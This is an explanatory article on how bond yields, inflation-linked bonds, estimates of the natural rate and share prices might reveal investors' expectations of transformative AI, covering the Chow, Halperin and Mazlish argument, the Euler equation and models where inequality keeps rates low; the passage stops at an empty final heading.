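# Stock Prices, Interest Rates and Economic Statistics as Indicators of AI-Driven Growth

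## How bond and stock prices carry expectations about the economy

Economists use data to judge whether artificial intelligence is changing the pace of economic growth, or is about to. Official statistics on investment, employment and output per hour cover what has already happened. Financial market prices, above all government bond interest rates and share prices, depend on what investors think will happen years from now. Both are relevant to the debate over transformative AI, meaning AI that changes living standards on a large and lasting scale, through much faster growth, mass automation of labour or a threat to human survival. Someone who expects such a change within the life of a 30-year bond has reason to trade on it today.

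*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note from the board of the US central bank (the Federal Reserve, or Fed), describes a gap between financial markets, where prices react strongly to news about AI, and output and employment figures, which so far show few signs of a broad transformation. Interpreting that gap requires understanding how prices come to reflect forecasts.

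### A bond with one payment

The simplest case is a zero-coupon bond, which makes one payment at a fixed date and nothing before it. Suppose the bond pays $1,000 in 30 years. Its yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until the borrower repays, so that

price = 1,000 / (1 + yield)^30.

A bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in 30 years costs $552 at a yield of 2% and $231 at 5%. Because the payment is fixed, a higher yield means a lower price. The effect is smaller when the payment is closer: a bond that pays $1,000 in one year costs $980 at 2% and $952 at 5%, a difference of about 3%. Yields usually move in small steps, so traders count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise of ten basis points, from 5% to 5.1%, lowers the price of the 30-year bond by nearly 3%.

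Suppose the bond yields 2%, which puts its price at $552, and a large group of investors becomes convinced that everyone will demand 5% a year from now. The bond would then be worth about $243. Investors who believe this don't want to own it at $552, so they sell, which pushes the price down long before the year is out. Today's price therefore reflects beliefs about the future. Investors may disagree with one another or be wrong, and the price depends most on the beliefs of those with the most money and the greatest willingness to bear risk.

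The 5% in the example is close to the present yield on 30-year Treasury bonds, the long-term debt of the US government. That yield was 5.234% on 25 November 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026), and over the preceding year it had ranged from 4.632% in February to 5.664% in October. A 30-year zero-coupon bond whose yield rose by the same amount would have lost about a quarter of its value in those seven months. Prices of ordinary Treasury bonds swing less because the bonds pay interest twice a year. Many things besides AI can move yields this much, so economists separate yields into components.

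### Taking a yield apart

A nominal yield is a return in dollars. A real interest rate is what remains after subtracting expected inflation. To see what goes into a ten-year nominal yield, compare two ways of lending for ten years: buying a ten-year bond, or buying a one-year bond and reinvesting the money in a new one every year. The second lender earns whatever short-term rates turn out to be. The first gives up that flexibility and usually wants something extra for it. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog defines the term premium as the difference between the returns an investor expects from these two strategies. A nominal yield therefore has three parts:

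nominal yield = expected real short-term rates + expected inflation + term premium,

where the first two are averages over the life of the bond. Covitz and Engstrom (2026), in *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, use a finer version with two premiums, one for the risk that inflation surprises investors and one for the risk that real rates do.

The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* splits the ten-year Treasury yield into two parts. On 19 November 2026 the yield was 5.04%. The bank's model attributed 3.72 percentage points of this to the average overnight interest rate that investors expected over the next ten years, and 1.31 to the term premium (the parts don't sum to 5.04 because of rounding). The 3.72 points include expected inflation, and separating that from the expected real interest rate requires a different kind of bond.

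Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS, are US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that the interest rate is fixed, while the principal, the sum the government owes, follows the Consumer Price Index. Each half-yearly interest payment is half the fixed rate times the adjusted principal. When the bond matures, the government repays the original or the adjusted principal, whichever is greater, according to TreasuryDirect. If prices rise by 25% over the life of a $1,000 bond with a 3% rate, the holder gets back $1,250, and the last interest payment is $18.75 instead of $15. Because the holder has locked in a return in purchasing power, the yield on TIPS is a real interest rate.

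Subtracting the real yield on inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) from the yield on ordinary Treasury bonds of the same length gives the inflation breakeven, the average inflation rate at which the two would pay equally well. On 16 November 2026, the ten-year nominal yield was 5.12% and the real yield was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), so the breakeven was 2.20%. If inflation averages more than that over the ten years, the buyer of TIPS earns more than the buyer of the ordinary bond.

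A breakeven can differ from expected inflation because investors may pay extra for protection against inflation, or demand extra yield for holding a bond that is harder to sell. This difference seems to have been small recently. Covitz and Engstrom compared the far end of the breakeven curve with survey forecasts and found both near 2% over the past few years, which implies an inflation risk premium of about zero. Morningstar (2026) puts the 30-year breakeven close to 2.3% for the past five years. Most of the movement in long-term yields over that time therefore came from something other than changes in expected inflation.

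With the breakeven in hand the split can be finished, at least roughly. Taking 2.2 points of inflation out of the 3.72 leaves expected real short-term rates of about 1.5%, so that

5.0 ≈ 1.5 (real short-term rates) + 2.2 (inflation) + 1.3 (term premium).

The first and last terms add up to 2.8, close to the yield on TIPS. So the TIPS yield excludes inflation but still includes a term premium. It can rise because lending for ten years seems riskier to investors, even if their growth expectations haven't changed. Worry about government debt could cause such a rise.

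No one can observe the term premium directly, and models of it can disagree about the same bonds over the same months. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the housing economist Tom Lawler compared how three standard models explain the rise in ten-year yields between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026. Two attributed nearly all of the rise to higher expected short-term rates, while the third attributed slightly less than half of it to the term premium.

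A forward rate is the interest rate that investors can lock in today for a future period, and it can be calculated from current yields. For example, the San Francisco Fed's figures of 4.72% for the two-year yield and 5.04% for the ten-year yield give a forward rate of about 5.1% for the eight years in between. Forward rates help with distant dates because those for years far ahead are less sensitive to the central bank's next few decisions.

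### The natural rate of interest

Central banks raise short-term interest rates to fight inflation and lower them to fight recessions. The natural rate of interest, written r*, is the short-term real rate that would prevail once such temporary disturbances have passed. If a lasting change in the economy's growth rate affects interest rates at all, it should affect r*.

No market quotes r*, and Milton Friedman told the American Economic Association in 1967 that a central bank "cannot know what the 'natural' rate is". Economists still have to infer it. They can ask forecasters where they expect the Fed's policy rate and inflation to settle in the long run, then subtract the inflation rate from the policy rate. The same subtraction works for the Fed's own policymakers, whose median long-run projection in March 2026 was a policy rate of 3.1% with inflation at the 2% target, which implies an r*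 of 1.1%. The statistical models in the New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* estimate r* and the economy's trend growth rate from data on output, inflation and the policy rate. Economists can also estimate r* from TIPS prices, after using a model to remove the premiums.

Estimates of r* differ widely. The St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC's Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026) compares six for the last quarter of 2025, ranging from a little under 1% to a little over 3%. The highest is a forward rate from TIPS that hasn't been adjusted for premiums. Estimates agree more on direction. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many US estimates have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020, after decades of decline. Similarly, a global estimate on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street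 Economics fell from about 3% in the early 1990s to below zero after the financial crisis, then rose by about a point after the pandemic. Still, if AI added half a point to r*, that would equal about a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest of the St. Louis Fed's six estimates.

Policymakers disagree about whether AI calls for higher or lower real interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch contrast Michael Barr, a governor of the Fed, with its chair, Kevin Warsh, and the former governor Stephen Miran. Barr expects AI to raise r*, because firms will want more capital and households that foresee higher wages will save less. Warsh and Miran argue that AI lowers production costs and holds down inflation, which lets the Fed keep real rates lower without overheating the economy. Barr's argument is about saving and investment, while theirs is about how much demand the economy can absorb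 before prices rise, so evidence that AI reduces inflation would not by itself refute Barr.

### Shares, and why bonds are easier to read

A share is a claim on a firm's future profits, and nobody fixes those in advance. That gives its price two reasons to move. Consider an artificial share that makes a single payment in 30 years, which investors expect to be $1,000, and suppose they require a return of 8% a year. The share is worth about $99. If they come to expect $2,000, its price doubles. The price also doubles if they still expect $1,000 but are content with a return of 5.5%. An observer who sees only the price cannot know which of these happened. Worse, the two causes can cancel. Let the expected payment double while the required return rises from 8% to 10.5%, and the share is worth about $100, almost exactly what it was before. Enormous news about profits would have left no trace.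 (Real shares pay out over many years, which changes the arithmetic and leaves the problem as it is.)

The required return comes from the discount factor, which is the value to investors today of a unit of consumption at a future date in a given state of the world, before allowing for how likely that state is. An extra unit is worth more to people when they have less, so the discount factor is higher in lean states. Suppose next year is equally likely to be prosperous or lean, and the discount factor is 0.90 in the prosperous state and 1.00 in the lean one. A safe bond that pays one unit in either state costs 0.95, the average of the two discount factors, and yields 5.3%. A share that pays 1.5 units in the prosperous state and 0.5 in the lean one also pays one unit on average, but it costs only 0.925 because it pays most when a unit is worth least. Its expected return is therefore 8.1%. The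 gap of just under three percentage points is the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the general form of this calculation:

price = expected value of (discount factor × payment).

The price of a share depends on both its future payments and the discount factor applied to them, and both are uncertain. A safe zero-coupon bond is certain to pay one unit, so its price depends only on the expected discount factor. This is why some researchers look for beliefs about transformative AI in government bonds, although data centres and chip makers seem the more obvious place. If investors expect a much richer future, an extra unit of consumption in that future is worth less to them now, and bond prices should fall. A movement in share prices alone does not reveal this change.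 Inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS) isolate the discount factor best, since ordinary bonds fix the payment only in dollars. Both cases assume that investors trust the government to pay.

### Three meanings of AI-driven growth

AI-driven growth can mean any of three things, and an investor would have to believe something quite different for each.

One way AI can raise measured growth is through a building boom. Data centres, chips and power plants count towards gross domestic product (GDP) while firms are buying and installing them, whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for them. In the first quarter of 2026 the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%, and Fed economists put the contribution of AI-related investment at about 0.73 points, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports. That contribution is what remained after subtracting 0.45 points for net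 imports of computers and their parts. This growth comes from building AI, while the term "AI-driven growth" fits better where the main source is AI doing or improving work.

AI might give productivity a one-time boost. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. Productivity grew faster while the bulb was spreading. Once everyone had one, growth returned to its earlier rate, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. If AI raised output per hour by 10% over a decade in this way, growth would be about one percentage point a year faster for ten years and then return to normal.

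The most radical possibility is a lasting acceleration in growth, with labour largely automated. As long as some essential tasks need people, the supply of people limits what AI can add. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that once no essential task needs people, growth is likely to accelerate until physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, becomes the new bottleneck. Theorists disagree about how fast growth could then become. According to the survey of growth models in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Jones contrasts explosive growth with growth held back by bottlenecks, and Davidson finds that automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

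A one-off gain in output and faster annual growth have very different effects over time. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 1.8 times as large after 30 years. With a one-off gain of 10% on top, it is twice as large. If it grows by 10% a year instead, a rate chosen only for illustration, it is 17 times as large. Outcomes between these two are also possible. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, conclude that generative AI resembles the electric dynamo and the microscope more than the light bulb, because it sets off further inventions and makes research more efficient. They expect a sustained gain in productivity after a long wait. This gain does not require machines to replace most workers.

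A building boom makes firms compete for funds now, which should raise real yields while the boom lasts, and it raises the share prices of equipment suppliers. A one-off gain should mainly affect interest rates over the decade in which it arrives, with much less effect on forward rates beyond it. A lasting acceleration in growth should also raise those distant forward rates, at least on the simplest theory of saving. The pattern across maturities is therefore one clue to which is happening, but the unobservable term premium obscures expectations most at distant maturities. A rise in both the ten-year real yield and the share index is, on its own, consistent with all three.

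## Why faster growth or a risk of extinction should raise real interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect to be dead. In January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to infer from bond yields how soon investors expected transformative AI. They published it as a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, developed it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and were still revising the paper in June 2026. Their argument runs as follows:

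1. Transformative AI would bring either much faster economic growth or human extinction.
2. People who expect either outcome save less.
3. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract funds, so long-term real interest rates rise.
4. Long-term real interest rates are low.
5. So investors do not expect transformative AI in the next few decades.

Step 4 was true of the years just before the post. The 30-year real yield in the US averaged 0.7% in 2022 and was below zero in March of that year, though it ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. A buyer who held it to maturity would lose about 70% of the purchasing power invested. The post did not insist on step 5, since investors could instead be wrong. In that case, anyone who saw the mistake could profit by betting that real yields would rise.

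Step 1 uses the paper's extreme definitions, in which "aligned" transformative AI raises world economic growth above 30% a year, enough to double output in less than three years, and "unaligned" AI kills everyone. These definitions leave out AI that raises growth from 2% to 5%, and AI that leaves people alive but poor or powerless. The two extremes are useful because both should raise real interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth might raise their price, so a share index could stay flat even as investors grew more confident that one of these outcomes was coming.

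### The saving equation

Steps 2 and 3 rest on the Euler equation, which describes how people divide their spending between now and later. Consider someone who can either spend one more unit of purchasing power today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. Write u′(C) for what an extra unit is worth to a person who consumes C, which falls as C rises. Spending the unit today is worth u′(C₀). Lending it brings back e^r units next year (slightly more than 1 + r, because interest here compounds continuously), each worth u′(C₁). The lender values those future units less for two reasons: impatience, at a rate ρ, and a yearly risk δ that nobody will be alive to spend them. People adjust their saving until the two options are equally good:

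u′(C₀) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × E[u′(C₁)],

where E stands for the average over possible futures in which people survive, weighted by their probability. If lending were the better option, people would lend more, and competition among lenders would push r down.

To get a formula for r, economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ). The number γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra unit half as much as before. If γ is 2, it is a quarter as much. Suppose also that consumption growth, measured in logarithms, follows a bell curve with average g and standard deviation σ. Then

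E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)] = e^(−γg + ½γ²σ²),

and putting this into the Euler equation gives

r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ².

(Chow and colleagues write σ for γ in their post, and for 1/γ in their paper.)

Impatience, ρ, is the interest rate people would require to delay consumption even if their consumption stayed level. A 1% yearly risk of extinction has the same effect as raising ρ by one percentage point, so it raises r by one point. The term γg reflects consumption smoothing. People who expect to be richer next year want to spend some of that wealth now, so they will lend only if the interest rate is high. The last term reflects precautionary saving. A fall in consumption hurts people more than an equal rise helps them, so people who are unsure about their future save more, which lowers r. This effect is tiny in ordinary times. If consumption growth typically differs from its average by two percentage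 points, precautionary saving lowers r by less than a tenth of a point even when γ is 2.

With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction and no uncertainty, the formula gives these real interest rates:

| Growth per year | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

No real rate in the historical data that Chow and colleagues examined exceeds 5%. However, the formula predicts the level of interest rates poorly in normal times. At γ = 2 it gives 5% for an economy growing at an ordinary 2%, while the ten-year real yield was 2.92% in mid-November 2026 and below −1% in early 2022. Chow and colleagues respond that growth of 30% would outweigh whatever else moves interest rates.

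The table also assumes that people know how fast the economy will grow. When they don't, the precaution term can become large. Wachter and Wachter (2026) model an economy in which AI brings expected long-run growth of about 7% a year, but with substantial risk. They use separate parameters for smoothing over time (the equivalent of γ, set to 1) and dislike of risk (set to 3). If growth would otherwise be 2%, smoothing alone should raise the safe interest rate by about five percentage points, but in their model the rate rises by about half a point.

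Fear of a disaster that leaves survivors, unlike fear of extinction, lowers bond yields. After a war or an economic collapse, a safe bond may still pay, and people who have lost most of their income would value the payment highly, so people who fear such an event want to hold bonds. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish this mechanism from extinction, after which nobody values the payment. If investors mainly fear an AI catastrophe that most people would survive, real yields could fall as the fear grows.

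### From a probability to a yield

Even a chance of transformative AI can raise real yields. Take an inflation-linked bond that makes one payment, worth $1,000 at today's prices, in 30 years. At a real yield of 2%, it costs $552. Now suppose investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that, before the bond matures, humanity either dies out or becomes so rich that an extra $1,000 is worth almost nothing to anyone. If nothing changes in the other 90% of cases, the bond is worth about 10% less today, or $497, and its yield rises to about 2.36%.

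More generally, a probability p that the payment loses all its value multiplies the price by 1 − p. Spread over the T years of the bond's life, this adds

−ln(1 − p) / T

to the yield. The table gives the addition in percentage points, where p is the chance of the change before the bond in question matures. (The formula uses continuous compounding, so it gives 0.35 for the example above instead of 0.36.)

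| Probability before maturity | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

The growth rate does not appear in this calculation because, once growth is fast enough to make the payment nearly worthless, still faster growth makes no difference. Only the probability of such growth matters. A 10% chance of 30% growth therefore adds about a third of a point to the 30-year yield. Multiplying the 28 extra points of growth by 10% would wrongly give about three points.

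A risk of extinction as large as researchers report would raise real yields only slightly. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine-learning researcher who answered put the chance that human-level AI leads to extinction, or to a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10%. If bond investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year real yield would be only about 0.35 percentage points higher. The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield moved by three times as much between February and October 2026.

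Shorter-term bonds provide a stronger test. If investors saw a 50% chance of such a change within ten years, the ten-year real yield should be almost seven percentage points higher than otherwise. The yield was 2.92% in November 2026, so without AI it would have to be about −4%, which is hard to believe. This supports the authors' claim that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

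Their claim about the next 30 to 50 years is weaker. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real yield at 2.75% at the end of March 2026. A 50% chance of extinction over 30 years would add 2.31 percentage points to the yield, so 2.75% is compatible with that risk if the yield would otherwise have been about 0.4%. Real yields were below 0.4% for part of 2022. Even the 1.6% yield at the end of that year is compatible with a 50% chance if the yield would otherwise have been −0.7%.

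The result depends on what the yield would have been without AI, and there are good reasons to think it would have been low. Christensen and Rudebusch list several causes that economists have given for the long decline in real rates before the pandemic: slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. A 30-year yield of 2.75% could reflect expectations about AI to a fair degree if these forces are still strong, but very little if they have faded.

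The same caution applies to changes in yields. The 30-year real yield rose by 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026. If the whole rise came from a growing belief in transformative AI, and that belief started at zero, the formula would give a probability of 29%. But Halperin, in the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, says the rise since the pandemic is probably not due to AI, because central banks were raising rates to fight inflation. He told the Mercatus Center that technology firms' borrowing to build data centres is probably pushing rates up too. That borrowing would raise rates even if households did not expect transformative AI.

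The timing of the risk affects which yields should rise. Suppose investors see a 20% probability of extinction, all of it falling between ten and twenty years from now. The ten-year yield should not move, while the 20-year yield should rise by 1.1 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.74. Forward rates show the pattern more clearly, because they should rise by 2.2 points for years 10 to 20 and stay the same for other years. A rise in yields at all maturities would not fit this belief.

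The other is a test based on a result in Andrews and Farboodi, who show that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which a payment still has value. A change in p alone therefore lowers both prices by the same percentage. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one of the same maturity should fall by the same percentage, leaving the inflation breakeven between them unchanged. If the breakeven does change, something besides p has changed too.

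These figures are all upper limits, because they assume that the payment becomes worthless. If it keeps a fraction k of its value after the change, the addition to the yield is −ln(1 − p(1 − k)) / T. For example, suppose investors see a 20% chance that growth will rise from 2% to 10% for the last ten years of a 30-year bond. With γ = 1, the payment would keep about 45% of its value if growth rose, so the yield rises by 0.39 points instead of 0.74. A bond that matures soon after growth accelerates is therefore a weak indicator, even if investors are right about the date.

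### Growth expectations and real rates across countries

Chow and colleagues' simplest test of whether people behave as the Euler equation assumes is a set of charts comparing real yields on inflation-linked bonds at the end of each year with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data cover the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, and start between 1985 and 1999. Higher real yields tended to come before faster growth. Based on the US ten-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, a single line fitted to the data for all four countries would predict growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, though Chow and colleagues say that this takes the figures "far too seriously". The periods overlap heavily, so three decades of data contain only about three separate ten-year periods for each country. Population growth also slowed over the same decades, which may have lowered both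 economic growth and interest rates.

The paper's main test uses forecasts of growth instead of actual growth. The firm Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters in 89 countries for their ten-year outlook on growth and inflation. The authors compared these forecasts with ten-year real interest rates. For 14 countries, they measured real rates using the yields on inflation-linked bonds. For a much larger group, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. In both cases they also subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default, based on the price of insurance against it. They then estimated how much higher the real rate was for each additional percentage point of forecast growth.

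In the inflation-linked data, real rates were 0.60 points higher for each additional point of expected GDP growth and 0.65 points higher for each additional point of expected consumption growth. In the larger group, the figure was 0.19 for both. The authors consider their measures of real rate levels imprecise, so they put more weight on how rates changed when forecasts changed. When forecasters raised expected GDP growth by one point from one survey to the next, the real rate from inflation-linked bonds rose by 0.99 points on average. For changes over five years, the figure was 0.40, or 0.89 in the larger group. Across all their regressions, the estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53.

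The estimate of 0.53 corresponds to γ in the theory and is well below the values of 1 and 2 in the first table. If it held for large changes, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would add about four percentage points to the real rate, and a rise to 30% would add about 15. The sample can't be used to check this, because it excludes every case in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, to keep out noisy readings from volatile times. Changes in growth forecasts also explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates.

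Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. One of them, by Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, uses data going back to 1311. Chow and colleagues object to how such studies measure real rates. Inflation-linked bonds are recent (the US first issued them in 1997), so researchers who want a long history have to estimate expected inflation, typically by projecting it from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation over the past year was 3.7%, and such a projection would have put the next year's inflation at about the same level. Professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is large when the real rate is only a point or two. Default risk is another problem with very long histories. One such series rises sharply during the Napoleonic wars,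 when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay.

They also argue that short-term rates are misleading because the link between growth and real rates is reversed over a few years. When a central bank raises real rates above their natural level, growth slows. Data that mix this effect with the long-run one can easily show no link.

These criticisms are reasonable and explain why a real link might not appear in older data, but they do not establish that expected growth causes higher rates in the newer data. A test based on patent news would have come closer to establishing causation, but the 2023 version of the paper listed it as still in progress. The abstract of the December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term real rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the June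 2026 version more cautiously, as showing a positive correlation.

The estimated link between growth and real rates is too weak to be much help in detecting a moderate speed-up. Growth of 5% instead of 2% would add three percentage points to real rates if γ were 1, but only about 1.6 at the estimated average. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that long-term rates had already risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy, and that it would be hard to infer 5% growth from them. He said the method can do little more than rule out growth of 10% or 30% in the near future.

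### Growth that comes from new goods

The growth half of the argument rests on the assumption that richer people get less out of an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Making more of the same goods and making new ones may have opposite effects on saving. People have little reason to save for 2050 if they expect growth only to give them ten times as many shirts, but they have a strong reason if they expect money to buy a cure for ageing by then.

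Chow and colleagues accept the point in principle, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell, who shows that a steady arrival of new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however rich people become. In that case, the growth half of the argument fails, and real rates do not respond to the prospect of aligned AI. Chow and colleagues write that the argument depends on whether AI lowers the value of extra consumption, and growth is only a rough guide to that. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that he hopes AI will bring biomedical progress and new consumer goods, the kinds of growth for which the guide is least reliable.

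How much this weakens the argument depends on the mix of new goods and more of the same goods. Suppose consumption rises tenfold over 30 years and γ is 1. If people just have more of the same goods, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much at the end, and smoothing adds 7.7 percentage points to the annual real rate. If new goods make an extra dollar three times as useful as it would otherwise be, it is worth three tenths as much, and smoothing adds 4.0 points. New goods would have to make an extra dollar ten times as useful to eliminate the effect.

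One reply is that past growth also brought new goods, from antibiotics to smartphones, and real rates still tended to rise with expected growth. New goods may partly explain why the estimated effect is so small. But AI could change how much of growth comes from new goods. If it mainly automates existing work, it should make familiar goods and services cheaper, and the argument holds up well. If it mainly speeds up research, more of the growth may come from things that nobody can buy today. The objection doesn't weaken the argument about extinction risk, since people must survive to benefit from new goods.

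### Whether people facing extinction would save less

Some doubt that people would respond to a risk of extinction by saving less or borrowing more. A person who sees a 20% chance that everyone will die still has an 80% chance of needing a pension, and anyone who borrows heavily expecting extinction will have to repay the money if it doesn't happen. It can therefore seem sensible for people to plan only for futures in which their plans would matter.

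The Euler equation already accounts for most of this objection. A saver in the model gives no weight to futures in which humanity is extinct and full weight to the rest, so a 20% risk of extinction within 30 years makes saving for that date 20% less worthwhile. Cutting the interest rate by 0.74 percentage points over the same period would have the same effect. The theory therefore predicts slightly lower saving and no spending spree, so the lack of a spree is not evidence against it. The objection succeeds only if people act as though survival were certain, in which case the extinction term δ drops out of the equation.

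A related worry is that households are too short-sighted to react. Chow and colleagues reply that far-sighted investors could still move bond prices. This reply is more convincing for growth than for extinction, because an investor who bets on rapid growth by selling long bonds can spend the winnings, while one who bets on extinction gains only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to enjoy the money.

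The best evidence on behaviour comes from people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS treatment reached some parts of Malawi before others, people who could expect to live longer as a result saved more and spent more on education. In another study there, people invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected their overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live. In the US, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than carriers who learn later.

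These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. They may understate the effect of extinction, because people who expect to die early can still leave money to their children. But much of the investment studied is in schooling and livestock, which have little to do with the Treasury market, and the authors acknowledge that lower saving by some individuals need not raise interest rates across the economy. They found almost no research on how real rates respond to the risk of extinction itself.

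The closest example of a shared danger in the data is the Cold War, and the authors' post and paper give conflicting accounts of how people saved during it. The post says that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The paper says that a higher perceived risk went with more saving in American surveys, while a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s suggested less. Nuclear war is also an imperfect stand-in for extinction, because many people might survive it and need their savings.

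## How AI-driven growth could leave interest rates flat or lower

The argument that faster growth raises real interest rates treats society as a single consumer who gets richer whenever the economy does. But AI could raise profits and lower wages. Most people would then expect to become poorer even as total output grew, so they would want to save more. Whether this lowers interest rates depends on which assets they can buy and who can borrow from them.

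### Owners gain and workers lose

In a hypothetical economy, owners of capital consume 20 units this year and workers consume 80. Everyone expects AI to raise the owners' income by 40% next year, to 28, and to cut the workers' income by 5%, to 76. Total income would grow by 4%, from 100 to 104.

If impatience is 1%, γ (the dislike of uneven consumption) is 1 and nobody is uncertain, the Euler equation for one year becomes

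1 + r = 1.01 × (consumption next year / consumption this year).

This gives the interest rate at which a person would choose to spend exactly their income. For a single consumer whose spending grows by 4%, the rate is about 5%. It is 41% for the owners and −4% for the workers. At any rate between −4% and 41%, workers want to lend and owners want to borrow.

If the two groups can trade freely, they settle on an interest rate of 5%. Workers lend the owners 3.4 units this year and get 3.6 back next year, and both groups' consumption then grows by 4%. The interest rate is the same as in the single-consumer theory, even though all the gains went to the owners. The two rates also match for any other γ that both groups share.

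The workers' wish to lend sets the interest rate only if owners cannot borrow from them, perhaps because nobody accepts expected AI profits as security for a loan, and workers cannot buy the capital whose profits are about to rise. Workers can then lend only to one another, and since they all want to lend, the rate has to fall to −4% before they stop trying. Economists call such markets incomplete because people cannot buy insurance against, or a share in, everything that may affect their income.

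The result weakens quickly as owners become able to borrow more. The interest rate is about −2% if they can borrow one unit, 1% if they can borrow two, and 4% if they can borrow three. At 3.4 units, they have borrowed all they want, and the rate is back at 5%.

Some of this borrowing is already happening. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reports in *Progress and peril* (2026) that the five largest cloud computing companies are set to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026. It adds that this spending is outpacing the companies' free cash flow, so some are issuing debt. When a workers' pension fund buys that debt, workers are lending to the owners of AI, which pushes the rate back towards 5%.

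The argument about extinction is unaffected, because extinction would take away the future consumption of workers and owners alike.

### Growth of 11% with a safe rate near zero

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a full model along these lines in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the model, AI that can automate most human labour raises economic growth from 2% to 11% a year. With γ at 1 and impatience at 1%, a single consumer would then require a real rate of about 12%, but in Maresca's baseline the safe rate falls to near zero.

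The fall in interest rates starts with people who live on wages and have no access to markets in risky capital, so they can't buy a stake in the machines that will replace them. According to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, they save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They can put their savings only into safe assets, and the extra demand lowers the return on those assets.

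Meanwhile the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. An owner could borrow at an interest rate near zero and buy shares that return 20% on average, so the gap can last only if owners have reached a limit on borrowing, or if shares are so risky that owners don't want more of them.

*Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline in the Real Interest Rate* offers one explanation for the long decline in real rates. In its model, as a shrinking group of shareholders holds more of the capital, their consumption swings more with profits, so they want more safe bonds as protection. Workers also want more bonds because their wages become less stable. The added demand from both groups lowers real rates, even without AI.

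In Maresca's model, bond yields fall at every maturity, but only slightly, even when firms adopt AI very fast. So the bond market could look almost normal while investors fully expected growth of 11%. In that case, the low real yields of 2022 were not evidence against transformative AI, nor are the higher yields of 2026 evidence for it.

How far the model applies depends mainly on how many people cannot own capital. A government that gave every household a stake in AI firms, or taxed their profits and shared out the money, would make the economy behave more like one with a single consumer. Private saving could have some of the same effect. The BIS reports that the value of US households' shares has more than doubled relative to income since 2010, but this average can rise even if people who depend on wages own little more than before.

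The equity premium is a better check on whether workers' fears are already holding down safe rates. If they are, the premium should be widening, but the BIS finds that risk premiums on the largest US shares have shrunk markedly since the pandemic. The fears could still be lowering safe rates, but only if something else is outweighing their effect on the premium.

### A race to own capital before automation

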